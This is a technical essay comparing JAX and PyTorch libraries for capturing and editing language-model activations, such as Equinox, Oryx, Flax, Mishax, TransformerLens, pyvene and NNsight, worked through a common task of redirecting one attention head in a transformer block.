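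The developer of jaxray, a very small JAX library for caching and patching activations, complains that Penzai requires people to learn "new paradigms", such as models as pytrees and named axes. Equinox also represents models as pytrees, so that part of the complaint would apply to it too. According to a reply in Penzai's discussion forum, Penzai's layers were originally Equinox modules, and both are still just dataclasses registered as pytrees. The two libraries differ mainly in how much of the computation their conventions put into the dataclass fields.

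Equinox is also used widely enough that a researcher can expect it to keep working. *Jaxnasium* (2026), a reinforcement learning library, builds its networks, algorithms and simulated environments as Equinox modules.

### Replacing parts with `tree_at`

Equinox's editing tool is `eqx.tree_at`. It takes a function that points to part of a model, the model, and a replacement:

```python
last_layer = lambda m: m.layers[-1]
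new_mlp = eqx.tree_at(last_layer, mlp, new_linear)
```

The result is an edited copy, and `mlp` doesn't change. The pointing function can return a single weight array, a layer or a whole block, or several of these at once. As Equinox's *Manipulating PyTrees* explains, a user can also supply a function that builds the replacement from the old part, which makes it easy to wrap a layer in a new one. Searching by type takes more work than with `pz.select`. To reach the weight of every linear layer, users can flatten the model with a custom stopping rule and filter the resulting list, as Equinox's *Tricks (ensembles, surgery, custom initialisations, ...)* shows.

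Layer replacement works on large models too. Levanter, a library for training language models in JAX, uses it for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. Its `loraize` function returns a new model in which each linear layer, with weights $W$, becomes one that computes

$$(W + AB)x = Wx + A(Bx),$$

where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. In Levanter's *LoRA* tutorial, which the developers have since superseded with a more direct way to fine-tune, Llama 2 7B gets about 20 million new weights on top of its 6.7 billion. The adapted model answered 25.2% of a set of grade-school math problems correctly, up from 13.3%. Users can restrict the replacement to some layers with a text pattern that Levanter matches against each layer's path, such as `.*\.attn\..*` for the attention layers. A second tree, with the same shape as the model but with true or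 false at each leaf, tells the trainer which weights to update.

LoRA is an easy case because a linear layer is a module with one input and one output. If an attention layer computes its queries, keys and values with separate linear layers, the same trick would let a researcher record or change them. In general, `tree_at` gives access to whatever passes into or out of a child module.

It can't insert a step between two lines of a `__call__` method. Kidger and Garcia's example network happens to store its ReLU in a field called `activation`, so a user can replace it with a function that applies the ReLU and then runs another step. But the network uses the same `activation` after every layer except the last, so in a deeper version the edit would apply after each of those layers.

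To speed up compilation, some model authors store all the blocks of a transformer as a single block whose arrays have an extra dimension, and loop over that dimension with `jax.lax.scan`. This can make it harder to intervene on one block, because the model has no separate sixth block to replace. A new attention class would affect every block, so it would need an extra array to switch the intervention on in only one of them.

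Shared weights are the other problem. JAX assumes that a pytree is a tree, in which no part appears in two places. *Comparison*, from the rival library blox, lists shared layers as one of the main ways Equinox can surprise people. Equinox raises an error if someone builds a module that contains the same layer twice, but its check allows repeated arrays. If a language model uses one matrix for both the token embedding and the unembedding, and stores it in two fields, an edit to only one field will leave the old matrix in the other.

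### The common task in Equinox

Equinox's attention layer, `MultiheadAttention`, has five child modules. Four are linear layers, for the queries, keys, values and output, and the fifth is dropout, which randomly zeroes some attention weights during training. In Equinox 0.13.2, the attention weights are a local variable inside a function that the layer calls. The layer returns only its final output. It accepts a `process_heads` function, but that function receives only the queries, keys and values, and runs before the model computes the weights.

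The weights pass through the dropout module, so a researcher could put a custom module there. But Equinox runs this part of the code under `jax.vmap`, so the custom module would receive a single head's table of weights, with nothing to identify the head. Saving that table would store a tracer, even without `jit`.

A more reliable method is to replace the whole attention layer. The version below reuses the old layer's weights and as much of its code as possible:

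```python
from equinox.nn._attention import dot_product_attention_weights

class Box:                     # an ordinary object, not a pytree
    value = None

class EditedAttention(eqx.Module):
    old: eqx.nn.MultiheadAttention
    redirect: jax.Array        # one True or False per head
    box: Box

    def __call__(self, query, key_, value, mask, *, process_heads=None):
        old = self.old
        q = old._project(old.query_proj, query)
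        k = old._project(old.key_proj, key_)
        v = old._project(old.value_proj, value)
        if process_heads is not None:
            q, k, v = process_heads(q, k, v)
        weights = jax.vmap(
            dot_product_attention_weights, (1, 1, None))(q, k, mask)
        self.box.value = weights
        first = jnp.zeros_like(weights).at[..., 0].set(1)
        weights = jnp.where(
            self.redirect[:, None, None], first, weights)
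        out = jnp.einsum("hqk,khd->qhd", weights, v)
        return jax.vmap(old.output_proj)(out.reshape(len(query), -1))
```

For a model that keeps its blocks in a list and passes each attention layer a causal mask, the experiment is then:

```python
box = Box()

def edit(redirect):
    return eqx.tree_at(
        lambda m: m.blocks[5].attention, model,
        replace_fn=lambda old: EditedAttention(old, redirect, box))

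none = jnp.zeros(16, dtype=bool)
before = edit(none)(tokens)
recorded = box.value
after = edit(none.at[3].set(True))(tokens)
```

The first run redirects no heads, so `before` should match the unedited model's output, up to rounding. This is worth checking because most of `EditedAttention` is copied code that the researcher didn't want to change. It would be easy to leave out the two lines about `process_heads`. Equinox's *Attention* recommends that argument for rotary position embeddings, so without those lines the edited block could ignore token order and still produce plausible text.

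In Penzai, the researcher wrote a layer that handled only the attention weights. In Equinox, they also had to write the steps before and after, and the code depends on two private parts of Equinox that could change in any release. It also works only for models that use this attention class, so a model with grouped-query attention would need a different version of the code.

`Box` is an ordinary object rather than a Python list because JAX would build a new list each time it took the module apart. After a second edit, the model could be filling a list that the researcher has no reference to. The code above also assumes an uncompiled run on one prompt. Under `jit`, the box would end up holding a placeholder.

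The second half of the task can be done without copying any code, because `MultiheadAttention` accepts a separate mask for each head. A small wrapper could give head 3 a mask that allows only the first token and pass everything else to the original layer. The softmax would then put all of that head's weight on the first token. This works only because a mask can produce the pattern this experiment requires. A mask couldn't split a head's attention evenly between two tokens regardless of their scores, or record anything.

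### Returning every activation

Researchers who write their own models can build in access to intermediate activations from the start. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) did this in Equinox for *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, a study of how small transformers learn to copy from earlier in their input. Their model's main method, `call_with_all_aux`, returns a pytree of all the intermediate activations, and the usual `__call__` is a wrapper that returns only the output. The main method also accepts two trees of the same shape as that pytree. `cache` contains replacement values, and `cache_mask` marks which of them to use.

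This design requires no new classes for the common task. A researcher runs the model once, reads the attention patterns from the result, writes the first-token pattern into `cache` for one head, sets the matching entry of `cache_mask` to true, and runs the model again. Singh and colleagues did something very similar when they forced a first-layer head to attend only to the previous token. They kept this change throughout a training run to see how the rest of the network would learn if that step already worked.

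The ablations also show why easy access to every head is useful. Each layer of the model had eight heads. Switching off any one head in the second layer barely changed accuracy, except for the strongest head, whose removal lowered it by about 1 percentage point. But with only that strongest head left on, accuracy was still about 98%, and several of the others also did well alone. Switching off heads one at a time would have made most of them look useless, because the remaining heads could make up for the missing one.

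The design works with `jax.jit` because the activations leave the model as ordinary outputs. A standard training run took about 7 minutes on a 2018 laptop, compared with an estimated 330 minutes without compilation. The speedup was probably this large because the models were tiny, with two attention-only layers and vectors of length 64, and larger models may gain less. The same codebase supported two other papers on in-context learning, although most runs for the first used an older codebase. icl-dynamics' *In context learning dynamics in transformers* reports that its developers found Equinox's pytrees easier to work with than Haiku, particularly for interventions.

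That is decent evidence that Equinox suits researchers who train small models themselves. It has little bearing on pretrained models, because somebody would still have to write `call_with_all_aux` for each architecture and load the weights into it. jaxray is a lighter version of the same idea. The person writing a model function marks each interesting value with a `_save` call and gets a dictionary of activations back with the output. Version 0.1.0 has caching and patching, but ready-made transformers and helpers for patching sweeps are still planned.

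### XLens and IRTK

Two other projects also supply the models. Both imitate TransformerLens, a PyTorch library that reimplements well-known language models with named hook points at the intermediate values. Users can load a model and request its activations by name, without editing the model's code.

XLens does this in JAX. Its main example loads Llama-3.2-1B and calls `run_with_cache` with the name `blocks.0.hook_attn_out`, which returns the predictions and the output of the first attention layer. The developers say that the results match those of the Hugging Face library. But the newest packaged release, 0.1.1, has a warning that some features may not be fully functional. The example in the XLens repository also unpacks three values from `run_with_cache`, while the example for the packaged release unpacks two, so running the repository's example with the installed package will probably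 cause an error.

IRTK, the Interpretability Research Toolkit, is much broader. It covers GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-NeoX, Llama and Mistral models and has more than 170 analysis modules, including one with functions for forcing attention patterns. The models are Equinox modules, and IRTK loads pretrained weights into them with chains of `tree_at` calls. To capture and change activations, it passes a `HookState` through every `__call__`. Like `Box` above, this is a plain Python object that JAX doesn't treat as a pytree. Passing it as an argument means the hooks don't have to be stored on the model, so a forgotten hook can't affect later runs as it can in PyTorch. But recording still changes an object during the forward pass, so IRTK doesn't work as cleanly with `jit` as Singh and colleagues' code, which returns its activations.

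IRTK's developer describes it as "Initially vibe-coded by Opus, so YMMV", meaning that an AI model wrote the first version and results may vary. The project reports over 4,000 tests, which offer some reassurance, but if the same model wrote them, they could contain the same mistakes as the code. The 0.1.0 release has 170 modules, so probably no one has used most of them in serious research. A researcher trying either library should first compare its predictions with the original model's on a few prompts, then repeat one intervention whose result they already know. The second check is needed because a hook can return the wrong activation even when the model predicts every token correctly.

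## The case for capturing values from ordinary JAX code: Oryx, Flax and Mishax

XLens and IRTK need this kind of checking because each runs its own version of a model. Other JAX tools run the model developers' published code and capture its values from outside. Researchers don't have to rewrite the architecture, and unless they intervene on the model, its predictions come from the original code. They also get the developers' bug fixes and new model sizes.

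A value is hard to reach when it exists only as a local variable in somebody else's function. János Kramár reviewed the options for JAX in a 2024 progress update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Besides reading and replacing activations, researchers sometimes want to take gradients with respect to them or remove one direction from them. The tools differ in which of these operations they allow, and in whether somebody must first add a label to the model's code.

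### Oryx: naming a value and getting it back

Oryx is a JAX library for probabilistic programming, but its `harvest` module is useful for any function with interesting intermediate values. The basic operation is `sow`, which gives a value a name and a tag and returns it unchanged. This example is adapted from TensorFlow's *A Tour of Oryx*:

```python
def f(x):
    y = sow(x + 1.0, name="y", tag="intermediate")
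    return y * y
```

Other functions then transform `f` into new functions:

| Call | Result |
|---|---|
| `f(1.0)` | 4 |
| `reap(f, tag="intermediate")(1.0)` | `{"y": 2}` |
| `call_and_reap(f, tag="intermediate")(1.0)` | 4 and `{"y": 2}` |
| `plant(f, tag="intermediate")({"y": 5.0}, 1.0)` | 25 |

`reap` returns the named values instead of the output, and `call_and_reap` returns both. `plant` takes a dictionary of replacements as an extra argument. Here it sets $y$ to 5, so the output is 25 whatever $x$ is.

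These transformations work on the operations that JAX sees when it traces the function. Slightly simplified, the jaxpr of `f` is:

```
{ lambda ; a. let
    b = add a 1.0
    c = sow[name=y tag=intermediate] b
    d = mul c c
  in (d,) }
```

In an ordinary run, the `sow` line passes `b` on as `c`. `reap` gives a program that returns `b` under the name `y` and doesn't need the multiplication. `plant` gives a program with a second input, which replaces `c`. TensorFlow's *Module*, the reference page for `harvest`, describes this as turning functions with a particular side effect into pure functions. `harvest` automates the remedy in the JAX documentation, so the researcher doesn't have to change every function up the call chain.

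### Rewriting the recorded program directly

A jaxpr is a program that other programs can read, so in principle a researcher could do without `sow`. JAX's guide to custom interpreters shows how to write new transformations this way. The interpreter keeps a table of variables and goes through the jaxpr line by line. At each line it looks up the inputs, performs the operation and stores the result. An intervention is then one extra rule, such as "after computing `b`, store 5 instead". (Some of JAX's own transformations skip the written program. According to JAX's description of the jaxpr language, differentiation and batching do their work operation by operation during tracing.)

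This approach reaches every array operation in the forward pass, including the softmax, without changes to the model's source. But it is hard to find the right operation, because a jaxpr shows a softmax as a maximum, a subtraction, an exponential, a sum and a division, with variable names like `b` and `c`. To locate the attention weights of the sixth block, a researcher would have to look for the sixth division of that kind and assume that nothing else in the model follows the same pattern. With `sow`, the program contains a name for the value, and the researcher can look it up directly. JAX's guide also warns that its example relies on internal functions that could break at any time.

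### Repeated names and partial replacements

A transformer runs the same attention code in every block, so a line that sows `name="weights"` runs 28 times in Gemma 7B. TensorFlow's page on `sow` lists three ways to handle repeated names. In `strict` mode, a second value with the same name raises an error. In `append` mode, Oryx collects the values in a list. In `clobber` mode, each value overwrites the one before, so a researcher would get only the last block's weights, with no sign that the others were lost. A researcher can also put the block number in the name or, as TensorFlow's *oryx.core.nest* describes, give each block its own scope so that they can all use the same name.

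`plant` replaces a whole array, while the common task changes one head and leaves 15 alone. Kramár gets around this by sowing two more arrays at the same place, one for new values and one for a mask:

```python
new = sow(jnp.zeros_like(weights), name="new_5", tag="edit")
mask = sow(jnp.zeros_like(weights, dtype=bool), name="mask_5", tag="edit")
weights = jnp.where(mask, new, weights)
```

By default the mask is false everywhere and the model runs normally. For the common task, a researcher plants a mask that is true for head 3 and an array whose rows put all their weight on the first token.

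Kramár considers this enough for most daily work. When the new value depends on the old one, the researcher can run the model twice, first to collect the activation and then to insert the modified version. This method takes much more compute when changes build on each other. For example, interpretability researchers often replace an activation with the output of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates the activation as a sum of a few learned features. If they do this at every layer, the autoencoder at layer 2 needs an input that already reflects the replacement at layer 1, so the experiment takes a separate forward pass for each layer.

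All of this assumes that the model's code contains `sow` calls in the right places. These calls do almost nothing in a normal run, but Kramár notes that a codebase's maintainers may still need persuading to accept them.

### Flax: values at method boundaries

Many JAX models, including Google's reference version of Gemma, use Flax. Both its older interface, Linen, and its current one, NNX, have a `sow` method that a model's author can call on any value. Unlike Oryx's version, it only lets researchers read values. In Linen, `self.sow(...)` returns true or false depending on whether Flax stored the value, and the model's computation continues with the original variable. A Flax code change was meant to let researchers replace sown values too, but the current Linen documentation still describes the old behavior.

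In NNX, a researcher collects the sown values by wrapping the model:

```python
capturing_model = nnx.capture(model, nnx.Intermediate)
output, values = capturing_model(x)
```

The second argument sets which type of value to collect. If that type doesn't match the one in the model's `sow` call, Flax skips the value without raising an error. Authors can therefore leave `sow` calls in their code with little overhead, but a researcher who asks for the wrong type gets an empty result.

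Flax can also record values that nobody has marked. Linen's `capture_intermediates=True` saves what every module's `__call__` method returns, and passing `method_outputs` to `nnx.capture` saves what every method returns. Flax's *Extracting intermediate values* demonstrates the second option on a network with two linear layers. The ReLU is a plain function call with no module of its own, but Flax captures its result because the ReLU is the last step of a method named `features`. If the author had added another step after the ReLU in that method, Flax would have saved that step's result instead. So the values a researcher can read without markers depend on how the author divided the code into methods.

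For changing values, NNX has a `perturb` method that adds a stored array to an activation, though its documented purpose is to obtain gradients. The array is all zeros, so the output stays the same, and the gradient with respect to the array equals the gradient with respect to the activation. In Flax's example, a model returns three times its input. With an input of 1, the activation is 1 and its gradient is 3.

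The array can also be nonzero. If it were 4, the model would compute $3 \times (1 + 4) = 15$, so `perturb` can add any value to an activation. If an attention layer called `perturb` on its attention weights, a researcher could record the weights $a$ in one run and add $e - a$ for one head in the next, replacing that head's weights with the row $e = (1, 0, 0, \ldots)$. But `perturb` needs a marker, as `sow` does, and the model has to use the value it returns.

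### Intercepting a method call

Linen's `intercept_methods` is more powerful and needs no marker. A researcher supplies a function, and Flax calls it in place of each method in the model. According to Flax's *Module*, this function can change the method's arguments or result, or skip the method altogether. Interception ends when the `with` block ends, so the researcher doesn't have to remove a hook afterward. The Gemma library uses the same mechanism to swap in LoRA layers without changing the model's own code.

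Interception gets surprisingly far with the common task. In the reference code, the softmax is a function call inside the attention method, so an interceptor never sees the attention weights. But the next step, multiplying by the output matrix, is a module of its own, and its input contains the mixed value $r_i$ for each head and position. The experiment requires this to be $v_1$ everywhere, which it already is at the first position. Copying that value to all the other positions therefore has the same effect as changing the weights:

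```python
target = ("layer_5", "attn", "attn_vec_einsum")

def interceptor(next_fun, args, kwargs, context):
    if (context.method_name == "__call__"
            and context.module.path == target):
        equation, mixed = args
        mixed = mixed.at[:, :, 3].set(mixed[:, :1, 3])
        args = (equation, mixed)
    return next_fun(*args, **kwargs)

with nn.intercept_methods(interceptor):
    after = forward(params, tokens)
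```

Here `forward` is a short function that calls the model with its weights, token positions and mask. The axes of `mixed` are the prompt, the position, the head and the entries of the vector.

This completes the second half of the task without changing Gemma's source, but the first half, recording the attention weights, still isn't possible. The trick is also specific to this experiment. To make the head attend to the previous token instead, a researcher would need to get the value vectors from an earlier module call and mix them by hand.

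Penzai's documentation describes complex changes through `intercept_methods` as possible but "somewhat difficult to reason about". Penzai is a rival library, but the criticism is fair. The interceptor receives every method call in the model, and its author has to know which arguments each method takes. When several interceptors are active, they run in order, and any of them can bypass the ones after it. Flax also can't intercept some functions, such as a module's `__init__` method, methods marked with `nn.nowrap`, and functions stored in a module's fields.

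Penzai's converter for Flax models works by interception and doesn't support layers wrapped in one of Flax's own transformations. The documentation for *unflaxify_apply* recommends the converter only for exploration and migration.

### Mishax: editing the source as it loads

Accessing the softmax requires changing the attention method. The obvious way is to edit a copy of the codebase. Kramár objects that the copy goes out of date if the original is still under development, and a separate branch in the same repository has much the same problem.

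Google DeepMind's team instead kept a list of small edits and applied them to the current version of the code whenever they ran it. They released the tool for this as part of Mishax, a small library for interpretability research. Each edit pairs a code fragment with its replacement. `mishax.ast_patcher` finds the fragment in a class or function, swaps in the replacement, and runs the result without changing the files on disk.

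The patcher matches code by comparing syntax trees, the structures Python builds when it parses code. These trees contain no spacing or comments, so a patch still works after the code is reformatted or a comment is added, either of which could break a plain text match. If the developers rename a variable in the matched line, the researcher has to update the patch.

Patches can apply inside a `with` block or from the moment Python imports the module. A `with` block is useful in a notebook because it doesn't affect the rest of the session. Kramár says patching at import time may be more reliable, because other files sometimes keep their own reference to a class, and the patch then applies to those references too. The team also made sure that error messages and debuggers point to the patched code, which matters because the code that runs differs from the code in the file.

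Google DeepMind's *Mishax* comes with a warning that patching source code "violates some usual abstractions" and that careless use can make a codebase harder to maintain. Its developers advise using it in moderation. Programmers normally assume that they can rewrite the inside of a function as long as its inputs and outputs stay the same. A patch breaks that assumption, and the person who changes the patched line may not know that the patch exists. A few patches at important places, such as the attention weights and the residual stream, are probably manageable, but dozens would effectively be a second copy of the model.

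### A forward pass as a `for` loop

A patch can insert any code, including an Oryx `sow` call, which is the example Kramár gives. It can also insert a callback, which can read or replace the value as a PyTorch hook does. Callbacks allow any intervention at the places where they run. They are awkward to write, however, because the researcher has to describe the whole experiment as a function that some distant part of the model will call. Kramár wanted to write this instead:

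```python
for layer, name, value in (run := instrumented_forward_pass(tokens)):
    if name == "mlp_output":
        run.modified_value = autoencoders[layer](value)
output = run.retval
```

The loop visits the labeled values in the order the model computes them, and its body can read or replace each one. This example puts a sparse autoencoder at every layer in a single forward pass, whereas `plant` needed one pass per layer.

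Python doesn't make such a loop easy, because the forward pass has to stop deep inside nested function calls, wait for the loop body, and then resume. Python's generators can pause like this, but every function between the loop and the value would have to become a generator, which breaks assumptions in JAX and in neural network libraries. A second thread could do it too, but JAX isn't meant for that kind of use. Kramár's solution uses greenlets, from a Python library of the same name. A greenlet has its own stack of function calls but runs in the same thread as the code that started it. The loop works as follows:

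1. The loop starts the forward pass inside a greenlet.
2. When the model reaches a labeled value, a function called `yield_` pauses the pass and hands the value to the loop.
3. The loop body reads the value and may set a replacement.
4. At the next turn of the loop, `yield_` returns the replacement, or the original if there is none, and the model continues.
5. When the model finishes, the loop ends and `run.retval` holds the output.

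Since everything happens in one thread, `jit` can trace the model and the loop together. The values in the loop are then tracers, so the researcher has to return anything worth keeping as an output of the compiled function. If the whole loop sits inside a function passed to `jax.grad`, the researcher can differentiate almost any value with respect to any other, such as an activation in layer 20 with respect to one in layer 5. Values inside JAX's own loops and batching transformations need extra handling.

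Flax and Haiku keep some global state while a model runs, so using greenlets to switch back and forth between two forward passes can cause mysterious errors. `mishax.safe_greenlet` prevents this by requiring one pass to finish before the other continues. A researcher doing activation patching therefore can't advance the source and target runs side by side, and has to save the source activation first.

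`safe_greenlet` makes code easier to write and read by keeping the experiment in one place and in the order it happens. It doesn't make new interventions possible, since a callback at the same place could do everything the loop can.

### The common task on Gemma's reference code

Gemma's attention class computes the weights in one line, which applies a softmax and converts the result to the keys' data type. The patch wraps that expression in a call to `yield_`. The code below uses the simplified notation of Kramár's post, where the patching class is named `Patcher`; in the released library it is `ModuleASTPatcher`.

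```python
WEIGHTS = "jax.nn.softmax(padded_logits, axis=-1).astype(key_proj.dtype)"

modules.yield_ = yield_        # lets the patched code find the function
patcher = Patcher(modules, Attention=[
    WEIGHTS,                              # before
    f"yield_((self.path, {WEIGHTS}))",    # after
])
```

`self.path` is a Flax property that gives a module's location in the model, such as `("layer_5", "attn")`. The same patched line runs in every block, so the loop uses the path to identify the current block.

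```python
def experiment(params, tokens, redirect):
    run = instrumented_forward_pass(params, tokens)
    for path, weights in run:
        if path == ("layer_5", "attn"):
            recorded = weights
            first = jnp.zeros_like(weights).at[..., 0].set(1)
            run.modified_value = jnp.where(
                redirect[:, None], first, weights)
    return run.retval, recorded

none = jnp.zeros(16, dtype=bool)
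with patcher:
    before, recorded = experiment(params, tokens, none)
    after, _ = experiment(params, tokens, none.at[3].set(True))
```

The first call redirects no heads and records the weights of all 16. The second redirects head 3. `instrumented_forward_pass` runs the earlier `forward` function inside a greenlet.

Unlike the Equinox version, this code contains none of the steps before or after the softmax. Gemma's own code still computes the queries and keys, applies the rotary embeddings and the mask, and mixes the values, so the researcher can't leave one of those steps out. The Penzai version is about as short, but it needs a Gemma rewritten in Penzai's style. However, writing the patch required opening Gemma's source, finding the right line and working out that the heads are on the third axis of `weights`. A Penzai user could have found the softmax and the names of the axes by printing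 the model.

The function also returns `recorded` as an ordinary output, so it works under `jax.jit`. Because `redirect` is an array, one compiled version can test every head in turn. Like a hook, the patch has to be in place before JAX traces the function.

A patch that had no effect would be easy to notice here, because the loop would receive no values, `recorded` would stay unassigned, and Python would raise an error at the `return` line. Penzai's selectors give no such warning by default.

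Google DeepMind (2024) credits Mishax with enabling much of the interpretability work behind Gemma Scope, a collection of hundreds of sparse autoencoders for the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. This is good evidence that the approach works in a large project. But the Gemma Scope team worked at the company that makes Gemma. Outsiders may find it harder to keep their patches up to date, because they don't hear about changes to the codebase in advance.

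### When the weights never exist

Source patching can capture more values than the Oryx and Flax tools because it can put a label next to any line of Python, but it can't split an operation that runs inside a compiled kernel. Many fast implementations of attention use a fused kernel, a single piece of accelerator code that computes the mixed values directly from queries, keys and values. The kernel processes the attention table in small tiles and never stores the whole table, so there is no array of attention weights to capture with `sow`, an interceptor or a patch. Inspecting the jaxpr doesn't help either, because no operation in it produces the full table.

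Researchers can still change the queries, keys or values that go into the attention kernel, and the mixed values that come out. To record the attention weights, they can patch in a slower attention function that computes them explicitly. The model then runs their code instead of its developers' for that step, so they need to compare its output with the original model's, as they would after a full rewrite.

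## The case for hooks and tracing on PyTorch models

Researchers who study PyTorch models seldom have to write their own slower attention function. Most open-weight language models are available through Hugging Face's PyTorch library, transformers, and passing `attn_implementation="eager"` when loading a model usually selects a version that computes the full table of attention weights.

Much of the case for PyTorch is convenience. Developers usually release new models as PyTorch code, and the transformers library dropped support for JAX and TensorFlow in version 5. A researcher can often load a model's original code and attach a hook on the day it is released, without waiting for a rewrite.

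PyTorch also normally runs each operation as soon as Python reaches it (eager execution). A hook therefore receives actual values instead of placeholders, so it can add activations to a list on every run, unlike under `jit`, and an intervention that depends on an activation's magnitude can use an ordinary `if`. A researcher can also pause inside a hook with a debugger or pass the activation to other Python libraries.

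Plain forward hooks can't access intermediate values inside a module's `forward()` method, and they stay attached until someone removes them. PyTorch libraries work around the first problem in several ways, and most share one solution to the second.

### TransformerLens: named hook points

Neel Nanda created TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team. There were good open-source libraries for using and training language models, he found, but very little for studying their internals. His library relies on a small trick, which in simplified form looks like this inside an attention layer:

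```python
weights = self.hook_pattern(torch.softmax(scores, dim=-1))
mixed = weights @ values
```

`hook_pattern` is a `HookPoint`, a module that returns its input unchanged. The attention weights, previously a local variable, are now the output of this module, so a PyTorch hook can access them. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* explains that every hook point also has a name, such as `blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern`, so users don't have to search the module tree.

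Someone has to add hook points to a model's code. For years, TransformerLens built them into its own transformer, `HookedTransformer`, and loaded the weights of published models into it. The hook names were the same for every model, so an experiment written for GPT-2 would also run on Llama. But every new architecture had to fit into that one implementation, which Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls the library's biggest pain point. Support for new models lagged behind the field, and any difference from the Hugging Face version could be a bug.

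TransformerLens 3.0, released in April 2026, no longer reimplements models by default. Its new class, `TransformerBridge`, instead wraps the Hugging Face model. An adapter for each architecture records which modules are attention layers, feed-forward layers and so on, and the wrapper adds hook points with standard names. Larson reports that the library now supports 48 architectures, up from about two dozen model families in version 2.0. `HookedTransformer` still works but is deprecated. depscope's package index entry, *transformer-lens*, lists a later release, 3.1.0.

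This history counts against Penzai's approach, because TransformerLens's maintainers reimplemented models for years and decided it was too much work. However, Penzai's small, reusable layers may make each model easier to reimplement than it was with `HookedTransformer`.

One drawback of wrapping is that the wrapper can't start a forward pass in the middle, because Hugging Face's code contains the loop over the blocks. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, trying to do so raises an error, although the wrapper can stop a pass early. Starting at block 60 from a saved residual stream would avoid most of the computation when patching the late layers of an 80-block model.

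The wrapper also does some of the model's computation itself. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* describes how, for models like GPT-2, the wrapper builds the attention weights from the scores and applies them through `hook_pattern`. The step that the common task changes therefore runs partly in TransformerLens' own code. The project tests each adapter's output against the Hugging Face model's, which should catch most mistakes in that code.

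### The common task in TransformerLens

GPT-2's smallest version has 12 blocks with 12 heads each, so the sixth block and head 3 can serve again:

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
name = "blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern"

before, cache = model.run_with_cache(
    prompt, names_filter=name, prepend_bos=False)
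recorded = cache[name]

def attend_to_first(weights, hook):
    weights = weights.clone()
    weights[..., 3, :, :] = 0
    weights[..., 3, :, 0] = 1
    return weights

after = model.run_with_hooks(
    prompt, fwd_hooks=[(name, attend_to_first)], prepend_bos=False)
```

`run_with_cache` returns the predictions and the activations whose names match the filter. Without a filter, it stores every activation in the model. `run_with_hooks` attaches the hook, runs the model once and removes the hook. The hook returns a new array that replaces the old one for the rest of the pass. Editing the array in place would give the same predictions, but PyTorch saves the softmax output to compute gradients and raises an error in the backward pass if a hook has overwritten it.

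This code needs `prepend_bos=False` because TransformerLens otherwise puts a special beginning-of-sequence token in front of every prompt. It does this even for models trained without one, because heads often attend to the first position when they have nothing useful to compute. With the default setting, the code would still run without errors, but it would make head 3 attend to the special token instead of the first word.

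This version is about as short as Penzai's. The researcher didn't need to read GPT-2's source code, because the name and shape of the activation are in the documentation. They did need to know that the head axis is third from the end, which Penzai's named axes would have made unnecessary.

Fast implementations never store each attention head's separate contribution to the residual stream, but TransformerLens makes it available after a call to `set_use_attn_result(True)`. This option is off by default because it can use a lot of GPU memory.

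### pyvene: interventions as configuration

TransformerLens users describe an intervention with a function. In pyvene, a library that Wu, Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2024, they describe it with a configuration, which for simple cases is a dictionary:

```python
import pyvene as pv

edited = pv.IntervenableModel({
    "layer": 5,
    "component": "mlp_output",
    "source_representation": torch.zeros(768),
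}, model=gpt2)

_, after = edited(
    base=tokenizer(prompt, return_tensors="pt"),
    unit_locations={"base": 3},
)
```

This replaces the output of the sixth feed-forward layer with zeros at the fourth token. pyvene finds the matching module in GPT-2 and attaches the hooks. For activation patching, the researcher leaves out the fixed replacement and supplies a source prompt when running the model, and pyvene copies the activation from the source prompt's run. A configuration can list several interventions, which can have trainable parameters. For example, pyvene can learn a rotation of the residual stream that isolates the directions carrying a piece of information, then swap only those directions between two prompts.

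Penzai represents the model as data, whereas pyvene represents the experiment as a configuration. Users can save this configuration with any trained parameters and share it, so that others can apply the same intervention to the same model. A hook function is harder to share because it may depend on variables elsewhere in the researcher's notebook.

A configuration works best for operations its designers planned for, such as replacing, adding or swapping activations at a known component. The common task requires a change that isn't one of the standard operations, so a researcher would have to write it as a custom function. The dictionary would then contain only the change's location.

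### NNsight as published: the intervention graph

NNsight lets researchers write the experiment as ordinary-looking code inside a `with` block, called a tracing context. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, demonstrate it on Llama-3.1-8B. They give the model the prompt "The truth is the", and set three neurons in one feed-forward layer to 10 at the last token, which makes the model continue with "lie". With plain PyTorch hooks, this intervention takes six lines:

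```python
def switch_on(layer, args):
    args[0][:, -1, neurons] = 10

handle = mlp.register_forward_pre_hook(switch_on)
tokens = tokenizer(prompt, return_tensors="pt")
result = llama(**tokens)
handle.remove()
```

The NNsight version takes three:

```python
with llama.trace(prompt, remote=True):
    mlp.input[:, -1, neurons] = 10
    result = llama.output.save()
```

In the published design, which *NNsight and NDIF* presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, the code in the block didn't run as Python reached it. NNsight recorded the operations as a graph and executed them when the block ended. The formal definition starts with the model's own computation as a graph $C = (V, A, E)$, where $V$ contains values, $A$ contains operations (in practice, PyTorch modules) and the edges $E$ connect the two. An intervention is another small graph, with values $V'$ and operations $A'$, and two sets of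 edges join it to the model:

$$G \subseteq V \times A', \qquad S \subseteq V' \times A.$$

The edges in $G$, called getters, carry values from the model into the intervention, and the edges in $S$, called setters, carry results back. The combined graph can't contain a cycle, so an intervention can read block 5 and change block 20, but it can't use the output of block 20 to change block 5 in the same forward pass.

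Because the graph describes the whole experiment, NNsight can save it or send it to another computer. The drawback was that variables inside the block had no values while Python was building the graph. PyTorch could catch mismatched shapes early by using fake tensors, which have a shape and a data type but no contents. But an `if` that depended on an activation couldn't work in the usual way. JAX imposes much the same restriction.

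### NNsight today: code that runs alongside the model

The current package works differently. Version 0.8.4, from November 2026, runs the user's own code while the forward pass is under way. NNsight describes the process in its guide for AI coding agents:

1. When Python enters the `with` block, NNsight extracts the block's source code and compiles it separately.
2. A worker thread starts running this code.
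3. When the code asks for a module's `.output`, the thread waits until the model reaches that module. A PyTorch hook then hands over the value.
4. The model pauses while the code reads or changes the value, and continues when the code asks for another value or finishes.

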